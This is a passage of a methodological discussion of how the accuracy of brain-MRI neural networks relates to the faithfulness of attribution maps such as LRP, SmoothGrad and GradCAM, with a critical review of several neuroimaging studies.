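| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

For LRP, the false positive rate shows no clear trend with $R^2$. The rank correlation is −0.14, and it lies between −0.06 and −0.19 for the other three sets of LRP rules. The gyrus rectus has the second-lowest $R^2$ and the lowest false positive rate.

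Eight regions are too few to rule out a relationship, since a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6. The result also depends heavily on the two thickness measurements, whose ground truth is the least certain. Without them, the correlation for alpha2-beta1 is 0.49, which would mean that better networks had worse maps.

For SmoothGrad, the correlation is −0.68 and hardly changes without the thickness measurements. It just misses the usual threshold for significance, and most of the rates differ by only a few hundredths. Still, we would expect a trend in this direction from a method whose maps reflect the network.

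The $R^2$ values in the table seem to come from the 18-layer networks, while the maps came from the 50-layer networks. Siegel and colleagues report the same range, 0.27 to 0.88, for the 50-layer networks, so the order is probably similar.

A network's predictive accuracy can indicate little about the quality of its attribution maps. For example, GradCAM usually found the pallidum but almost never the putamen, although the networks for the two structures had the same $R^2$.

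Siegel and colleagues report that SmoothGrad performed well for networks of different accuracy, based on its average RMA in a "high-accuracy" and a "low-accuracy" group of tasks. They apparently compared each target only with others of the same type, which would explain why the hippocampus, with an $R^2$ of 0.72, is in the low group and the orbital gyrus, with 0.46, is in the high one. The average $R^2$ of the regional targets is about 0.66 in the high group and 0.57 in the low one, a difference too small for a strong test.

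### How much did the disease networks learn?

Accuracy can also make a network look better than it is. Labeling everyone healthy would be 75% accurate. The networks reached 83% and 80% on the two artificial diseases, so they made only about a third fewer errors than that baseline on the first disease and a fifth fewer on the second.

Both regions must have contributed something, but one may have contributed much less than the other. To see how much less, suppose the network judges for each region whether it is on the patients' side of the cut-off, and diagnoses the disease only if both are. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that these judgements are right. If the regions and the errors are independent, then

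$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+q_1q_2}{2}$$

A network that always judges one region correctly and guesses about the other ($q_1=1$, $q_2=0.5$) reaches the baseline accuracy of 75%. An accuracy of 83% requires $q_1q_2=0.66$. The network could have judged each region correctly 81% of the time, or the caudate perfectly and the gyrus rectus correctly only 66% of the time. For the second disease, the product is 0.60, so the network could have judged the weaker region correctly as little as 60% of the time.

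The regression networks predicted the caudate and the hippocampus much better than the gyrus rectus and the postcentral gyrus, which suggests that the disease networks learned the cortical region less well in both diseases. If the disease networks had estimated each region as well as the regression networks did, their accuracies would have been about 86% and 85%, assuming normally distributed measurements and errors. Their accuracies were lower, so they probably learned at least one region less well than the regression networks did. They had fewer training scans (about 23,400 instead of 36,600), and a yes-or-no label contains less information than a measurement.

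If a map for the first disease marks the caudate brightly and the gyrus rectus faintly, the method may be understating the gyrus rectus, or the network may hardly have learned it. Testing the network on a subset of people can help show which, without new training. Among people with a small caudate, patients and controls differ only in the gyrus rectus, so a network that can tell them apart has learned the gyrus rectus. The same comparison among people with a large gyrus rectus would test whether the network has learned the caudate.

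### Do better networks rely more on the hippocampus?

For real disease, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) asked in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* whether more accurate networks rely more on brain regions already known to matter. They trained ten 3D networks, each with a different tenth of the data left out, to distinguish 254 healthy people from 409 patients with Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment. For each network, they summed each person's LRP relevance inside the hippocampus and correlated these sums with hippocampal volume across people.

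The correlation between hippocampal volume and relevance in the hippocampus had a median of −0.84 and ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across networks, so the maps assigned more relevance to the hippocampus in people with a smaller one. Networks with a stronger negative correlation tended to be better at distinguishing mild impairment from normal cognition ($r=0.61$, $p=0.059$).

With only ten networks, this is a hint at most, and some of it may follow from how LRP works. LRP divides the network's output, so total relevance is higher for people the network classifies as ill. People who are ill also tend to have a small hippocampus. Relevance and volume would therefore be somewhat correlated whichever brain regions the network relied on, and hippocampal volume did correlate with the relevance of the whole brain, at −0.62. A more accurate network's output follows the diagnosis more closely, which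 should strengthen the correlation even if the network doesn't rely more on the hippocampus. Using the hippocampus's share of the total relevance would avoid much of this problem.

Dyrba and colleagues' choice of rules is another reason for caution. They used z-plus in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the fully connected ones, a combination that produced false positives in 72% of people in Siegel and colleagues' hippocampal task.

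In a second, more direct test of the network, Dyrba and colleagues simulated atrophy by halving the grey matter values inside a cube three centimetres wide. They moved the cube through the brain and recorded the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease at each position. The probability rose when the cube was in regions that the average LRP maps had marked. This is better evidence that the network relies on those regions, although they ran the test on only one healthy person.

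They also compared the network with hippocampal volume alone. In an Australian sample, the network separated dementia patients from controls with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, and volume alone reached 0.93. In another sample, volume did slightly better (0.917 against 0.913). A network that measured only the hippocampus could therefore be about as accurate as this one. But so could a network that used other regions affected by the disease, so the accuracy doesn't show which features this network uses.

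### Equal accuracy, different features

The seven schizophrenia networks may have reached the same accuracy in different ways, but GradCAM's own errors made their maps hard to interpret. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) provide another possible example in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*. They used R2\* maps, which show how fast the MRI signal decays at each voxel. In grey matter, this rate closely follows the amount of iron, which often increases in the basal ganglia of people with Alzheimer's disease.

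Tinauer and colleagues trained 3D networks on 226 scans from patients and 226 from controls. Average accuracy was 77.0% when the skull was removed from the scans, and 75.9% when it was left in and the training penalised relevance outside the brain. The researchers then computed LRP maps and clustered them by similarity. For the networks trained with the penalty, the clusters largely matched the diagnoses once the maps had been aligned to a standard brain, and the average maps highlighted the basal ganglia. For the networks trained on scans without the skull, the maps depended more on the outline and volume of the brain. The researchers conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model.

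That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence has two weak points. The accuracies are only roughly equal, because they varied by five or six percentage points between random splits of the data. And the second kind of training directly rewarded certain LRP maps, so the maps may have changed more than the features the network uses. The network itself did change, however, since networks trained without the penalty on the same scans with the skull left in were only 64.2% accurate.

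A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network and two vision transformers to predict age from UK Biobank scans. The convolutional network had an average error of 2.66 years and the better transformer 2.67. The two models might still have used different signs of ageing, since many parts of the brain change with age and a subset of these changes may be enough to predict age.

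The researchers compared the networks' predictions because they considered attribution maps too unreliable to show whether the designs relied on different brain regions. Diseases and habits affect different parts of the brain, so if one network relied mainly on the hippocampus and another on the frontal lobes, the same illness should raise the predicted age more in one network than in the other. They examined six neurological and psychiatric conditions, along with factors such as blood pressure and grip strength, and found no substantial differences between the designs.

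This is reassuring for studies that only use the predicted age. It is weaker evidence that the networks use the same voxels, because networks that use different regions would make the same predictions if those regions age and are affected by disease together. The larger training set may also explain some of the contrast with Tinauer and colleagues' results, since a network trained on over 27,000 scans instead of a few hundred is less likely to rely on an accidental feature of the data.

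### When a poor map counts against the method

Poolpol and colleagues argue that an attribution method should reflect a model's decisions regardless of how well the model predicts, because faithfulness refers to what the model has learned and not to the underlying task. Their breast MRI network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, but the best maps still clearly outperformed a random order in the deletion test. They leave open whether the methods would rank the same for a stronger network.

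A deletion test can work with a weak network because it compares the map with the network's behaviour. A ground-truth benchmark compares the map with a region that defines the task, so it only works if the network has learned to use that region. An untrained network, the extreme case, has not learned to use the hippocampus, so a faithful map could highlight any part of the scan, and a low score would not mean that the attribution method had failed.

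Oliveira and colleagues scored only the correctly classified images, but this doesn't exclude images that the network classified correctly by chance. Suppose a network can identify the class of half the images and picks at random between two equally common classes for the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, but a third of its correct answers will be due to chance. At 90% accuracy, that share falls to one in nine.

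For regression, a low $R^2$ can have quite different causes. Let the target $y$ have a variance of 1, and consider two networks:

$$\hat y_1=0.27\,(y+e),\qquad \hat y_2=0.5\,y+m$$

The first network measures the right region crudely. Its error $e$ has a variance of 2.7 and also comes from inside the region. The second network measures the region well but adds a term $m$, which has a variance of 0.48 and comes from unrelated features elsewhere in the brain. Both have an $R^2$ of 0.27. A faithful map of the first network would lie entirely inside the mask. About two thirds of the variation in the second network's output comes from outside the mask, so a faithful map of it could score badly.

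The network for the short insular gyrus also had an $R^2$ of 0.27, but SmoothGrad's maps suggest that it was more like the first. They almost always ranked the target region among the top three. SmoothGrad gets information about the target only through the network, so it is unlikely to have found this small fold so often unless the network was sensitive to it. The network's low accuracy is therefore a poor explanation for why LRP put strong relevance far from the same fold in most people.
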